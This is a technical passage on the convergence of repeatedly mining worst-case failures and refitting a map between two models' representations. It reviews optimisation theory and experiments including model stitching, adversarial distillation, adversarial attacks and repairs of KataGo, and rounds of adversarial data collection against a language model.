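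In the last row, 1/2 replaces the anchor at 1 instead of joining it. The worst-case error doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, and the worst input is now 1. If 1 then replaces 1/2, refitting gives the first line again, and the procedure can alternate between these two lines forever.

Failures move when refitting lowers the error on the mined input but raises it elsewhere, so the worst-case error doesn't fall. The procedure converges to the floor when the worst-case error gets arbitrarily close to the smallest value possible for that kind of map. Error can still grow at some inputs during convergence, as it did here at 0 and 1, where it rose from 0 to 1/8 while the worst-case error halved. Telling the two outcomes apart therefore requires the worst-case error over all allowed inputs, not the error on the inputs already found. The floor in this example comes from the shape of the map, but collisions also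 create a floor, which remains however flexible the map is.

### The Remez exchange algorithm

Mathematicians have studied this procedure for almost a century in the case of a polynomial that approximates a known function on an interval. Pachón and Trefethen (2008), in *Barycentric-Remez Algorithms for Best Polynomial Approximation in the Chebfun System*, describe the standard method, which Evgeny Remez published in 1934. It always keeps two more anchors than the degree of the polynomial, so three for a straight line. Each round has three steps:

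1. Find the line whose errors on the three anchors have the same size h and alternate in sign.
2. Find the input where this line has the largest error.
3. Swap that input for one of the anchors so that the errors on the three anchors still alternate in sign.

In the v² example with anchors at 0, 1/4 and 1, the line v − 3/32 has errors of −3/32, 3/32 and −3/32 at those points. Its largest error is 5/32, at 1/2, and has the same sign as the error at 1/4, so 1/2 replaces 1/4. Refitting at 0, 1/2 and 1 gives v − 1/8, which is the best possible line.

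The algorithm converges even though it discards an anchor each round, because every exchange raises h. The algorithm also gives a lower bound on the floor. De la Vallée Poussin proved that if a line's errors alternate in sign at three inputs, the smallest of those errors in absolute value is at most the floor. After the first round above, the floor must therefore be between 3/32 and 5/32. The line is optimal when the smallest error at the three inputs is as large as the largest error over all inputs.

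Convergence is fast if the function is twice differentiable. For a polynomial of degree n, the error gap after every n + 2 exchanges eventually becomes roughly proportional to the square of the gap before them. A second version of the algorithm replaces all the anchors at once with local maxima of the error, and achieves this rate in every round. In a related problem with polynomials of degree 300, *Optimal sampling rates for approximating analytic functions from pointwise samples* (2016) reports more than 80 rounds for the one-at-a-time version and 18 for the other. Adding several distinct failures per round may also speed up fitting maps between models.

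These guarantees depend on the Haar condition. A family of functions with n coefficients satisfies it if no function except the zero function has more than n − 1 zeros. Straight lines satisfy it because they have two coefficients and at most one zero. Affine functions of two source coordinates don't, because they have three coefficients, including the offset, but a function such as v₁ − v₂ is zero along an entire line. Goldsztejn (2023), in *Optimality Conditions for Multivariate Chebyshev Approximation*, cites Mairhuber's theorem that the condition always fails when the inputs fill a region with two or more dimensions.

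Without the condition, there may be infinitely many best maps, and we can no longer tell from the order of the signs which anchor to discard. *Optimizing polynomials for floating-point implementation* (2008) adapts the Remez algorithm to polynomials with missing terms, which can violate the condition, but notes that nobody has proved that the adapted version converges. For representations with thousands of coordinates, convergence has to be proved another way.

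### Keeping all the anchors

The more general method also minimises the largest error on the anchors, but it keeps every anchor. One chooses the map T and a number t so as to minimise t, subject to

‖T(f(x)) − g(x)‖ ≤ t for every anchor x.

If every allowed input were an anchor, the smallest possible t would be the error floor, E. Since there may be infinitely many allowed inputs, the cutting-plane method starts with a few and repeatedly adds the one where the current map has the largest error. Blankenship and Falk published this method in 1976, and *Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (Turan, Jäschke and Kannan, 2023) describes it as the basis of most later methods for such problems.

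In round k, let Tₖ be the fitted map, tₖ its largest error on the anchors and eₖ its worst-case error over all inputs. Fitting only the anchors can't be harder than fitting every input, so tₖ ≤ E. Since E is the lowest worst-case error any map can achieve, E ≤ eₖ. Later rounds can therefore reduce the worst-case error by at most eₖ − tₖ. In the v² example, the first round gives 0 ≤ E ≤ 1/4, and in the second both bounds equal 1/8.

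Harwood, Papageorgiou and Trespalacios (2019), in *A note on semi-infinite program bounding methods*, give a short proof of convergence, which we can apply to maps. Let xₖ be the worst input for the map Tₖ, added in round k. Every later map has an error of at most E on xₖ, because xₖ is then an anchor. If the coefficients stay bounded, any infinite sequence of maps must contain some Tₖ and a later map that are arbitrarily close to each other. The later map's error on xₖ is at most E, so the error of Tₖ on xₖ, which is its worst-case error eₖ, is at most slightly above E. The same reasoning applies to any infinite selection of rounds, so eₖ approaches E.

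Convergence requires the coefficients to stay within a bounded range. With too few anchors, some coefficients can grow without limit. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) states boundedness as a requirement on the starting constraints. A varied set of starting anchors or an explicit cap on the coefficients is enough to keep them bounded.

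For a finite collection, such as a million prompts, the procedure must also stop. In each round, the worst input is either new, which can happen at most a million times, or already an anchor, in which case tₖ = eₖ and the map is optimal. If the source has d coordinates and the target has one, Helly's theorem on convex sets implies that some set of at most d + 2 inputs has the same error floor as the whole collection. For a source with 2,048 coordinates, that is at most 2,050 of the million prompts, though the search may add many others before it finds them.

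### How the guarantee fails

The proof requires the best possible fit to the anchors in each round. This is practical to find for affine maps, because the largest distance is a convex function of the coefficients, so every local minimum is global. This isn't true for neural networks, or for affine maps fitted to the KL divergence after the target's later layers, so training can stop at a poor fit. Later maps may then have errors well above E on old anchors, and the search can keep returning the same inputs. The measured tₖ is also no longer a lower bound on the floor, so a large remaining error could come from poor training or from a real limit.

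The last step of the proof fails if the search is inexact. The map still becomes accurate on the inputs that the search finds, but these may not be the worst ones. Harwood and colleagues disproved an earlier claim that finding any violated constraint is enough for convergence. Their example maximizes a number z between −1 and 1, subject to 2z ≤ y for every y between −1 and 1. The answer is −1/2, because y can be −1. With no constraints, z starts at 1. Suppose the search returns y = 1, which lowers z to 1/2, then y = 1/2, which lowers z to 1/4, and so on. Each constraint it finds is violated, but z approaches 0 instead of −1/2.

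They also proved that the procedure converges if each search finds a violation that is at least a fixed fraction of the largest one. For maps, the error found must exceed tₖ by at least, say, 10% of the amount by which the true worst-case error exceeds tₖ. Any positive fraction works, so the search can be quite crude. Gradient ascent from random starts doesn't guarantee even this, because it can miss the same narrow peak in every round while finding smaller failures elsewhere.

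Dropping anchors breaks the first step, since later maps no longer have to be accurate on xₖ. In the v² example, the fit then alternates forever between two lines. With convex fitting and a finite collection, it is safe to drop anchors whose errors are below tₖ, provided tₖ has risen since any were last dropped. Dropping them leaves tₖ unchanged, and because tₖ never falls, the procedure can't cycle back to an earlier set of anchors.

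Even when all the conditions hold, convergence can be slow. Turan and colleagues give a problem with one unknown in which the lower bound starts at 4 and the true optimum is 8. Adding the most violated constraint each time takes more than 20 rounds to get within 10%, although one well-chosen constraint gives the exact answer. They therefore choose constraints by how much each raises the lower bound, which takes fewer rounds but requires a harder search. *An adaptive discretization method solving semi-infinite optimization problems* (2019) reports finding no earlier analysis of how fast the original method converges.

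### What ridge regression does instead

Most people fit maps by ridge regression, which doesn't minimise the largest error, so the cutting-plane proof doesn't apply. For linear maps, another argument shows that the procedure still approaches the lowest worst-case error any such map can achieve, provided that the search always finds the worst input and that an input counts again each time the search returns it.

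Adding an input with error e and leverage lev raises the minimised ridge objective by exactly e²/(1 + lev). In the v² example (with no penalty), the input at 1/2 has error 1/4 and leverage 1/2, so the total squared error rises from 0 to (1/16)/1.5 = 1/24.

The objective can't grow too fast. Let M* be a map that reaches the floor. Its error is at most E on every anchor, so with n anchors the minimised objective is at most nE² + λ‖M*‖². The leverages can't stay large either, because

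Σ log(1 + levₖ) ≤ d log(1 + nR²/(dλ)),

where d is the number of source coordinates and R is the length of the longest source representation. The right side grows only logarithmically with n, so the share of rounds with a leverage above any given level shrinks towards zero. In nearly all rounds, the objective therefore grows by almost e². If e exceeded E by a fixed margin in a fixed share of rounds, the objective would eventually pass its limit. The share of rounds with a worst-case error clearly above the floor must therefore tend to zero.

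This allows occasional bad rounds, such as the rise to 0.144 in the table, so keeping the best map rather than the last one is sensible. It also means that removing duplicate anchors can do harm. Least squares with one copy each of 0, 1/2 and 1 stays at a worst error of 1/6, because the search returns 1/2 every round and the filter discards it as a duplicate.

A large set of ordinary anchors slows convergence. In the v² example, least squares with anchors at 0, 1/2 and 1 reaches the floor only if half of the total weight is on 1/2. A map fitted on 12,800 texts, as Sadeghi and Becker's are, will barely change when one more text is added, unless that text has high leverage. Giving mined inputs more weight would speed up convergence.

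### How often a search can find something new

The arguments so far cover linear maps or assume perfect fitting. The eluder dimension gives a bound for any family of maps, including neural networks, if the true relation belongs to the family. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the value at each input can't be determined from the values at the earlier ones.

Lu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process*, define it in two steps. An input x is ε-dependent on earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if any two functions T and T′ in the family that satisfy

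√(Σᵢ (T(xᵢ) − T′(xᵢ))²) ≤ ε

also differ by at most ε at x. The eluder dimension at accuracy ε is the length of the longest sequence in which no input is dependent on those before it, at some fixed accuracy of ε or coarser.

In this procedure, T is the true relation and T′ is the fitted map. If the map fits the anchors to within ε in total and the search finds an input with an error above ε, that input can't be ε-dependent on the anchors. This can therefore happen in at most as many rounds as the eluder dimension. As in the exactly linear case, the search only has to find an input with an error above ε if there is one, and it need not be the worst.

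For linear functions with coefficients of length at most R and inputs of length at most 1, the eluder dimension is of order d log(R/ε). The logarithm appears because fitting is now approximate. An anchor with a very short representation determines the slope in its direction only roughly, so the refitted map can still have a larger error on a longer representation in the same direction. With d = 4,096 and R/ε = 1,000, the formula gives about 28,000, up to a constant factor.

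Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, proved that the number can be exponentially large for even the simplest neural network. A ReLU unit computes max(0, θ·x + b), so it outputs zero until the weighted sum becomes positive. For one such unit, with the combined length of θ and b at most R, the eluder dimension is at least

(R/4ε)^(d/2).

With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and only ten source coordinates, this is 25⁵, or almost 10 million.

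The proof places many points on a sphere so that no two are very close. For each point u, some unit outputs ε at u and zero at all the other points, so checking those other points doesn't reveal whether the true relation has a bump at u. The number of points that fit on the sphere grows exponentially with the dimension, and so does the number of inputs the search may have to check.

This is a worst case over all relations the family can express, and real representations may need far fewer rounds. Nonlinearity alone doesn't make the eluder dimension large. Li and colleagues also consider parity functions, which multiply some subset of d inputs that are each +1 or −1. These functions are far from linear, but their eluder dimension is at most d. For neural networks in general, though, the bound is too large to guarantee convergence in any practical number of rounds.

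### Rates for a flexible map that passes through every anchor

Kernel interpolation is a nonlinear method with known rates. It builds the map from bumps centred on the anchors,

T(v) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(v, f(xᵢ)),

where K(v, u) might be exp(−‖v − u‖²), and chooses the coefficients cᵢ so that the map is exactly right on every anchor. With enough anchors it can approximate any continuous relation, so the remaining question is how many it needs.

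*Analysis of target data-dependent greedy kernel algorithms* (2021) studies f-greedy, which adds the input with the largest error each time, as the procedure here does. An earlier result guarantees that the error after n anchors is of order n^(−ℓ/d) or better, where ℓ is larger for smoother kernels and d is the number of input coordinates. The 2021 paper notes that f-greedy converges faster than this guaranteed rate in experiments.

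At the guaranteed rate, halving the error multiplies the number of anchors needed by 2^(d/ℓ). With ℓ = 2, that is a factor of 2 for two coordinates, about 1,000 for 20 coordinates and 2²⁰⁴⁸ for 4,096. Fewer anchors would be needed if source representations vary mainly in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, as they may. But even with 20 directions, high accuracy would require many anchors unless the relation is very smooth.

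Another rule, P-greedy, does not use the target. It adds the input where the existing anchors leave the most uncertainty, measured by a kernel version of leverage. *Convergence rate of the data-independent P-greedy algorithm in kernel-based approximation* (2016) proves a rate of n^(−β/d + 1/2) for functions of smoothness β, and reports about n^(−β/d) in experiments. P-greedy requires only the source model, so using it to choose the starting anchors before any search for disagreement would take little compute.

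### Bemporad's algorithm for neural networks

Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, applies the whole procedure to neural networks. The setting is close to that of a map between models, because the true function is available at any input and the aim is to approximate it with a small worst-case error. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Evaluate the true function at some starting inputs, chosen at random or on a grid.
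2. Train the network to minimise a smoothed version of its largest error on these inputs.
3. Search the whole allowed set for the input with the largest error.
4. Add that input with its true value, and return to step 2 unless the error is below a chosen threshold or the budget has run out.
5. Return the network from the round with the smallest worst-case error.

The smoothing in step 2 is necessary because the maximum depends on only one input at a time, and it changes abruptly when a different input becomes the worst. This makes it hard for efficient optimisers to minimise. If r₁, …, r_N are the errors on the current inputs, Bemporad minimises

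(1/γ) log Σᵢ (e^(γrᵢ) + e^(−γrᵢ)),

plus a small penalty on the network's weights. As γ grows, this approaches the largest absolute error. For two errors of 0.1 and 0.3, it is 0.315 with γ = 10 and 0.300 with γ = 100. With γ = 10, the larger error has about 8.5 times as much influence on the gradient as the smaller one, compared with three times under squared error. An optional term adds a little mean squared error, which discourages the network from fitting the mined inputs at the expense of ordinary ones.

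Step 3 searches with DIRECT, which divides the allowed set into smaller and smaller boxes and evaluates the error in each. It needs no gradients, and if it runs long enough, it samples close to every point. Step 5 is included because the worst-case error can rise between rounds, as it did in the examples above.

To bound the error at inputs that the search never evaluated, Bemporad assumes that the true function and the network are Lipschitz continuous, with constants K₁ and K₂. Moving the input by a distance s then changes the error by at most (K₁ + K₂)s. If the search has evaluated a point within δ/(K₁ + K₂) of the worst input, it follows that

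worst-case error ≤ largest error found + δ.

DIRECT always gets that close eventually, but one needs the constants to know when. Poor training in step 2 makes the network worse, but the bound still holds because it depends only on how thoroughly one searched the final network.

In the largest experiment, Bemporad trained a network to approximate a controller with four inputs. The controller's correct output is the solution of an optimisation problem, which is slow to solve each time. He started with 1,000 inputs and added 1,000 more found by search, then compared the result with the same network trained on 100,000 random inputs.

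| Training inputs | Training objective | Worst-case error | Mean squared error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 starting + 1,000 mined | Smoothed maximum, plus a little squared error | 0.065 | 0.00029 | 2,233 s |
| 100,000 random | Mean squared error | 0.399 | 0.00062 | 70 s |
| 100,000 random | Smoothed maximum | 0.398 | 0.00053 | 79 s |

Mining reduced the worst-case error to about a sixth with one-fiftieth as many training inputs, and the average error also fell. Changing the objective without mining made almost no difference to the worst case, so the gain probably came from the choice of inputs. Mining took about 30 times as long, mostly because the network had to be retrained after each addition.

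In a smaller test with three-dimensional inputs, Bemporad used 100 starting inputs and 50 mined ones to predict a pendulum's angle and speed a tenth of a second ahead. The largest errors were 2.8% and 5.7%. All of these error figures are the largest the search found, and each search was limited to 2,000 evaluations. In four dimensions, that is equivalent to a grid with fewer than seven points per axis, so the true worst-case errors could be somewhat higher.

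Bemporad notes that global search scales poorly with the number of inputs and may restrict the method to small problems. A grid with ten points per axis has 10,000 points for four inputs, but 10^150,528 for the pixel values of the photographs discussed earlier. For maps between models, the guarantee is realistic only when the allowed set is small enough to search thoroughly. A finite collection is small enough, and the outputs of a generator with only a few adjustable numbers might be too.

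## What has happened when models were retrained on the failures found?

The convergence results assume a thorough search, and for neural networks they also assume better training than anyone can guarantee, so the evidence for large models has to come from experiments. The experiments closest to this method fit stitching layers on adversarial images. Others retrain whole models on their own failures in image classification, Go and language understanding. Retraining usually fixed the failures already found, but its effect on new ones varied considerably.

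### Stitching layers fitted on adversarial images

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched together image classifiers with the same architecture. Some were standard networks, and some were adversarially trained, or "robust". Both networks stayed fixed while an affine map T between them learned to minimise the average over training images x, with correct labels y, of

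(1 − α) ℓ(h(T(f(x))), y) + α max_δ ℓ(h(T(f(x + δ))), y).

Here h is the target's later layers, ℓ is the classification loss and δ is a small change to the image. The maximum makes this a form of mining, because at each step an attack looks for the change that most increases the stitched network's loss, and training then adjusts the map to reduce that loss. Training uses only altered images when α = 1, and weights clean and altered images equally when α = 0.5.

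They then ran a standard set of attacks against the finished network and measured its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classified correctly. The attacks had not been used to fit the map, so this was a fresh search for failures.

When the map was fitted only on clean images, the stitched networks kept their clean accuracy in every combination but often lost their robustness, even when a robust network was stitched to itself. In that case, the identity map would have left the network unchanged, but fitting for clean accuracy produced a different map, which raised clean accuracy above the original network's and lowered robust accuracy.

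The table shows the results of fitting on adversarial images. "Collapses" means the stitched network puts most images in a single class, which gives a robust accuracy of about 10% on this ten-class dataset.

| Source → target | Stitched at early layers | Stitched at late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robust → robust | Keeps clean and robust accuracy | Keeps clean and robust accuracy |
| Standard → robust | Keeps clean accuracy and some robustness | Collapses with α = 1; keeps only clean accuracy with α = 0.5 |
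| Robust → standard | Collapses with α = 1; recovers part of the clean accuracy with α = 0.5 | Keeps robustness; clean accuracy is better with α = 0.5 |
| Standard → standard | Poor with either α | Collapses with α = 1; keeps only clean accuracy with α = 0.5 |

The collapses are classification failures and don't necessarily mean that the translation is bad. A standard network already misclassifies adversarial images, so when it is stitched to itself, even a perfect translation has a robust accuracy close to zero.

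The results with a robust target are more informative, because the target's predictions under attack mostly match the labels. A single affine map could work for both clean and attacked images from a robust source, but not from the late layers of a standard source. Collisions would explain this failure, since they are common between a standard source and a robust target.

Fitting a successful map between late layers is also easier than it looks. Balogh and Jelasity successfully replaced the last layers of an object classifier with those of a network that recognizes house numbers. Both networks sort images into ten well-separated clusters by that depth, so the map only has to match clusters.

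Athanasiadis and colleagues repeated the comparison of robust and standard networks using a better measure, agreement with the target's own class probabilities instead of accuracy on labels. They also fitted maps in several ways, including direct matching.

Maps fitted to the target's outputs collapsed when the target was a standard network and the images were adversarial. Neither direct matching nor a method that also matches the target's later layers collapsed in any combination. This is encouraging for the mining procedure, which fits the map to representations. However, direct matching generally reached the lowest agreement in the other cases.

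When the maps were fitted on the synthetic images described earlier, agreement on real images was consistently highest if both networks were robust. Anchors that collide with ordinary inputs therefore seem to harm the map less when the two models are insensitive to similar differences between inputs.

Athanasiadis and colleagues fitted and tested separate maps for clean and adversarial images, so their results can't show whether refitting a map on adversarial images would have made it less accurate on clean ones. Balogh and Jelasity tested one map on both kinds of image, but scored it against labels. Neither study ran the full procedure of repeatedly searching for failures and refitting the map on them.

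### Students trained where they disagree with a teacher

Adversarial distillation comes closer to the full procedure. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher stays fixed, like the target of a map, and for any input it produces the exact output the student should match. One such method, AdvFunMatch, searched for inputs near real training images, while two methods from 2019 used no real images.

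Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, trained a student together with a generator that turns random numbers into images. Each round had three steps:

1. The generator produces a batch of images.
2. One update changes the generator so that its images give a larger KL divergence between the teacher's output and the student's.
3. Ten updates change the student to reduce the divergence on the batch from step 1.

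The CIFAR-10 experiment ran for 80,000 rounds. The teacher, with 2.2 million parameters, had an accuracy of 94.7% on real test images. A student with 0.7 million parameters reached 89.7%, compared with 94.0% for a network of the same size trained in the usual way on 50,000 labelled images. A student with 0.2 million parameters reached 83.7%, compared with 91.0% for a network of its size trained that way. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the smaller student reached 94.1%, compared with 95.9% for distillation on all the real images.

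Most of the generated images looked like meaningless fine patterns. Training on them still taught the students a good deal about real photographs, which is some evidence that unnatural inputs can be useful for fitting. But these students learned to imitate the teacher's whole computation, and a map has far less freedom to fit strange inputs without getting worse on ordinary ones.

*Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2019) used a similar loop, with five student updates per round, each on a new batch. It measured disagreement by the average absolute difference between outputs. The gradients of squared error and KL divergence shrink as the student approaches the teacher, so the generator stops improving. Absolute error avoids this problem and produced the best student.

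| Dataset | Teacher | Student, real images | Student, mined images | Student, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.5% | 73.3% | 67.7% | 1.5% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 76.6% | 77.5% | 73.5% | 1.0% |

The search mattered, since students trained on random noise did little or no better than guessing, except on digits. The accuracies reported for students trained on mined inputs are somewhat optimistic, because Fang and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires real test images.

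Mining found useful inputs here, but not a small set of them. At the reported settings, the CIFAR-10 student trained on about 32 million generated images.

Fang and colleagues also tested whether the last inputs found were enough to train a new student. The task was to label every pixel in images of street scenes, and the score was the average overlap between predicted and true regions. The student trained alongside the changing generator scored 0.535, the same as a student trained on real images. A new student trained only on images from the finished generator scored 0.460. Inputs that expose the current student's errors are therefore not a complete training set for a new student, which may also need the inputs that exposed errors corrected earlier in training.

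These accuracies show that the students became good classifiers. They don't show how closely the students follow the teacher away from the real and generated images. Micaelli and Storkey tested this more directly:

1. Take a real test image that the student and the teacher both put in class i.
2. Change the image in 100 small steps that raise the student's probability for another class j.
3. At each step, record the difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for class j.
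4. Average over steps, images and classes.

The average difference was 0.09 on SVHN and 0.22 on CIFAR-10 for students trained on generated images, compared with 0.64 and 0.68 for students distilled on real images. On several images, the real-data student's answer changed to the new class while the teacher's probability for that class stayed at zero. The student trained on generated images behaved much more like the teacher near these boundaries, even though it was less accurate on CIFAR-10 images.

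This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the mined inputs, because the test started from real images that the student had never seen. It is weaker evidence about the worst case, because the steps follow only the student's gradient rather than maximizing disagreement, and an average of 0.22 could still include complete disagreement on many images.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting*, offer an explanation for the real-data student's failures. They consider networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and training inputs that lie in a subspace 𝒰 of the possible inputs. They prove that under idealised training, each teacher unit that influences training has a matching student unit with weights

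w = λ P(w*) + e,

where w* is the teacher unit's weights, P projects onto 𝒰, λ is a positive number, and e is perpendicular to 𝒰. On the training inputs, e has no effect, so training never corrects it.

This is the earlier problem of a direction the anchors never covered. In that case the ridge penalty set the uncovered coefficient to 0, but here e depends on the student's starting weights and can be arbitrarily large. A mined input off the subspace can reveal e and help correct it.

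The same framework explains a surprising earlier result, in which a network trained on adversarial images with another network's wrong labels did well on ordinary test images. Yang and colleagues point out that these labels, though wrong for the images, accurately record the other network's outputs. Likewise, a mined input remains a valid anchor when the target misjudges it.

### Old failures that return

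Both 2019 methods trained the student only on newly generated images. A student trained this way can lose what it learned from earlier images, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting and Distribution Mismatch in Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Data* (Binici, Pham and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a teacher that sorts points on a plane into three classes. By the third round, the student had lost much of what it had learned about one class, because none of the current training points lay where they would have preserved it.

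They made two changes to address this and a related problem. First, they rewarded the generator for images that the teacher responds to as it does to real data, for example by classifying them confidently. Second, they stored ten batches of earlier images and mixed some of these images into each round of training. The table compares the resulting accuracies with those of Fang and colleagues' method.

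| Dataset | Original method | More realistic images | More realistic images and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| SVHN | 94.7% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 70.0% | 92.3% | 92.9% |

Memory changed the final accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.1 percentage points. Its effect was clearer during training, when accuracy fluctuated less from round to round. This stability is useful when there are no real images for testing which round produced the best student.

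The large gain on Fashion MNIST came before memory was added. Much of it probably came from using more realistic images, although the original method is sensitive to its settings, and a poor choice may have made its 70% accuracy unusually low. Limiting the search to realistic inputs can therefore matter more than keeping old ones, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10.

*Robust and Resource-Efficient Data-Free Knowledge Distillation by Generative Pseudo Replay* (2022) describes training on imitations of old images instead of storing the originals. It reports that this also prevented the loss of accuracy, including when added to Fang and colleagues' method, and that the students were usually at least as accurate as those trained with stored images.

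All these comparisons measure accuracy on real images, which may understate forgetting. A student could lose its agreement with the teacher on thousands of strange mined images without misclassifying any more photographs. Measuring forgetting directly would require testing the final student on the inputs from every earlier round.

A map between two models can avoid this kind of forgetting. Ridge regression solves for the whole map again using all the anchors, old and new. A neural map trained for a few more steps on only the newest inputs could forget in the same way these students did.

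### Nine rounds of attack and repair in Go

The distillation studies didn't search for the worst remaining failure after training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) did this with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo plays far better than any human, but earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat it in 97% of games with a strategy that loses to amateurs. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, and KataGo doesn't detect the threat to the ring in time to prevent its capture.

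KataGo's developer began adding examples of this "cyclic" attack to its training in December 2022. The repaired program no longer lost to the original adversary, but the failures kept coming back in new forms:

- The earlier researchers trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of games against a version from May 2023.
- Tseng and colleagues continued that training, and the new adversary won 65% against a version from December 2023. Another adversary won 91% with a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, although this worked less well when KataGo searched further ahead.
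- The developer added positions from both attacks in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained yet another cyclic adversary, which won 56% against a version from May 2024.

In these repairs, the attack positions made up well under 1% of KataGo's practice games. Tseng and colleagues trained more intensively, alternating between training KataGo (the victim) and its adversary for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to keep its general skill. When the victim's results stopped improving, they trained the adversary to beat the new victim.

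They then played every adversary against every victim. The table shows the usual winner of each pairing for three successive rounds. Victim 2 trained against adversary 1, and adversary 2 then trained against victim 2.

| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim 1** | Adversary | Adversary | Adversary |
| **Victim 2** | Victim | Adversary | Adversary |
| **Victim 3** | Victim | Victim | Adversary |

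The lower left half shows that each victim usually defeated the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, provided it could search a little way ahead. The researchers attribute this to the victim's training data, which still included games from every earlier round. The diagonal shows that the next adversary still usually won.

The victims became resistant to more and more attacks, but new attacks could still be found. This differs from forgetting, in which each repair would have undone an earlier one and old adversaries would have started winning again. All nine adversaries used cyclic attacks, but their rings differed in size, shape, position and the stones inside. These differences barely matter to a human player, who can learn the general defence. The victims seem to have learned to handle particular versions of the attack without learning that general defence.

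The final adversary won 42% of games against the final victim, even when the victim used 65,536 "visits" per move, a measure of how far it searches ahead. Training that adversary took 26% as much compute as training the victim.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary from an early starting point, without using any of the intermediate victims. It won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits, well above the level needed for superhuman play. Training the adversary took less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim. It too learned a cyclic attack.

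Nine rounds of repairs made attacks harder to find and less effective, but did not remove the weakness. The same new adversary won only 4% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits, and more training didn't help it much. Against the unrepaired program, the original adversary had quickly learned to win at high visit counts.

Some rounds made the victim look safer than it was. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did relatively poorly against the victims they had trained to beat, but the round-9 adversary beat all of those victims, so the earlier searches had probably got stuck. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as repairing the victim, which limited the number of rounds.

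Changing the type of network didn't solve the problem either. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, and its developer had suggested this might cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong program with a transformer instead, and a retrained cyclic adversary still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

### Twenty rounds of adversarial data collection

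People searching for failures can invent examples that no gradient method would produce. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers wrote sentences about a set of ten paragraphs, and a language model had to decide whether each sentence followed from its paragraph. Other workers checked the labels.

The researchers collected data in three ways, with 20 rounds of 550 sentences for each:

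- **No model:** workers simply wrote sentences.
- **Fixed model:** workers saw a model's answers and earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled it.
- **Updated model:** workers did the same, but after each round the researchers retrained the model on all the data collected so far.

One study trained separate models on ordinary data, adversarial data collected against a fixed model, and adversarial data collected against an updated model. It tested all three on almost 1,000 sentences that experts had written without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate. It then stopped improving, while the models trained on adversarial data continued to improve. After 20 rounds, the model trained on updated-model data reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data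 model's accuracy was about 79%. The accuracy of the model trained on fixed-model data was between the two. Human accuracy was 93.2%.

A study with only a few rounds would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion. The likely reason is that the adversarial sentences were more varied and complex, so a small number of them gave the model little to generalise from. They were also longer and contained fewer superficial clues to the answer. A map with few anchors could behave similarly, because unusual inputs may cover the common directions poorly.

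The workers found it harder to fool the updated model as the rounds went on, while their success against the fixed model stayed roughly constant. Together with the higher test accuracy, this suggests that the updated model's failures became rarer and did not just move to other inputs. The data also helped a different language model, which reached 85.8% when trained on the updated-model data and 83.1% when trained on the ordinary data.

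The improvement was limited to the ten paragraphs. All three trained models did about as well as the starting model on two outside test sets for the same task. Wallace and colleagues also cite a large randomised study of question answering by Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in which one round of adversarial data improved accuracy only on adversarial test sets. Twenty rounds overcame this limit for new questions about familiar paragraphs, but not for other texts.

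Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because workers took longer to write and check it. But Wallace and colleagues consider adversarial data better value in the long run, because the ordinary data had stopped helping.

### Which of these settings resemble a map?

The experiments differ in ways that could affect whether retraining works.

| Setting | Inputs the search can use | Reference answer | Are earlier failures kept? | Test of the final model |
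|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching | Small changes to real images | Correct label or the target's own response | No, each step searches again | Adversarial images, including new attacks on the finished network |
| Distillation | Any image the generator can produce | The teacher's exact output | No, or only a small sample | Real images and paths across decision boundaries |
| Go | Any position reachable in play | Who wins the game | Yes | A newly trained adversary |
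| Data collection | Any sentence about ten paragraphs | A label that most human checkers agree on | Yes | New sentences from experts, and outside datasets |

Adversarial distillation is the closest match to refitting a map with a frozen target, because the teacher is also fixed and one run of it gives the exact answer for a new input. However, the student sees the original image, so with enough capacity it could learn to match the teacher on any input. A map sees only the source's representation of the image. Some of its failures can be impossible to repair because of collisions, where the source gives the same representation to images that the target represents differently.

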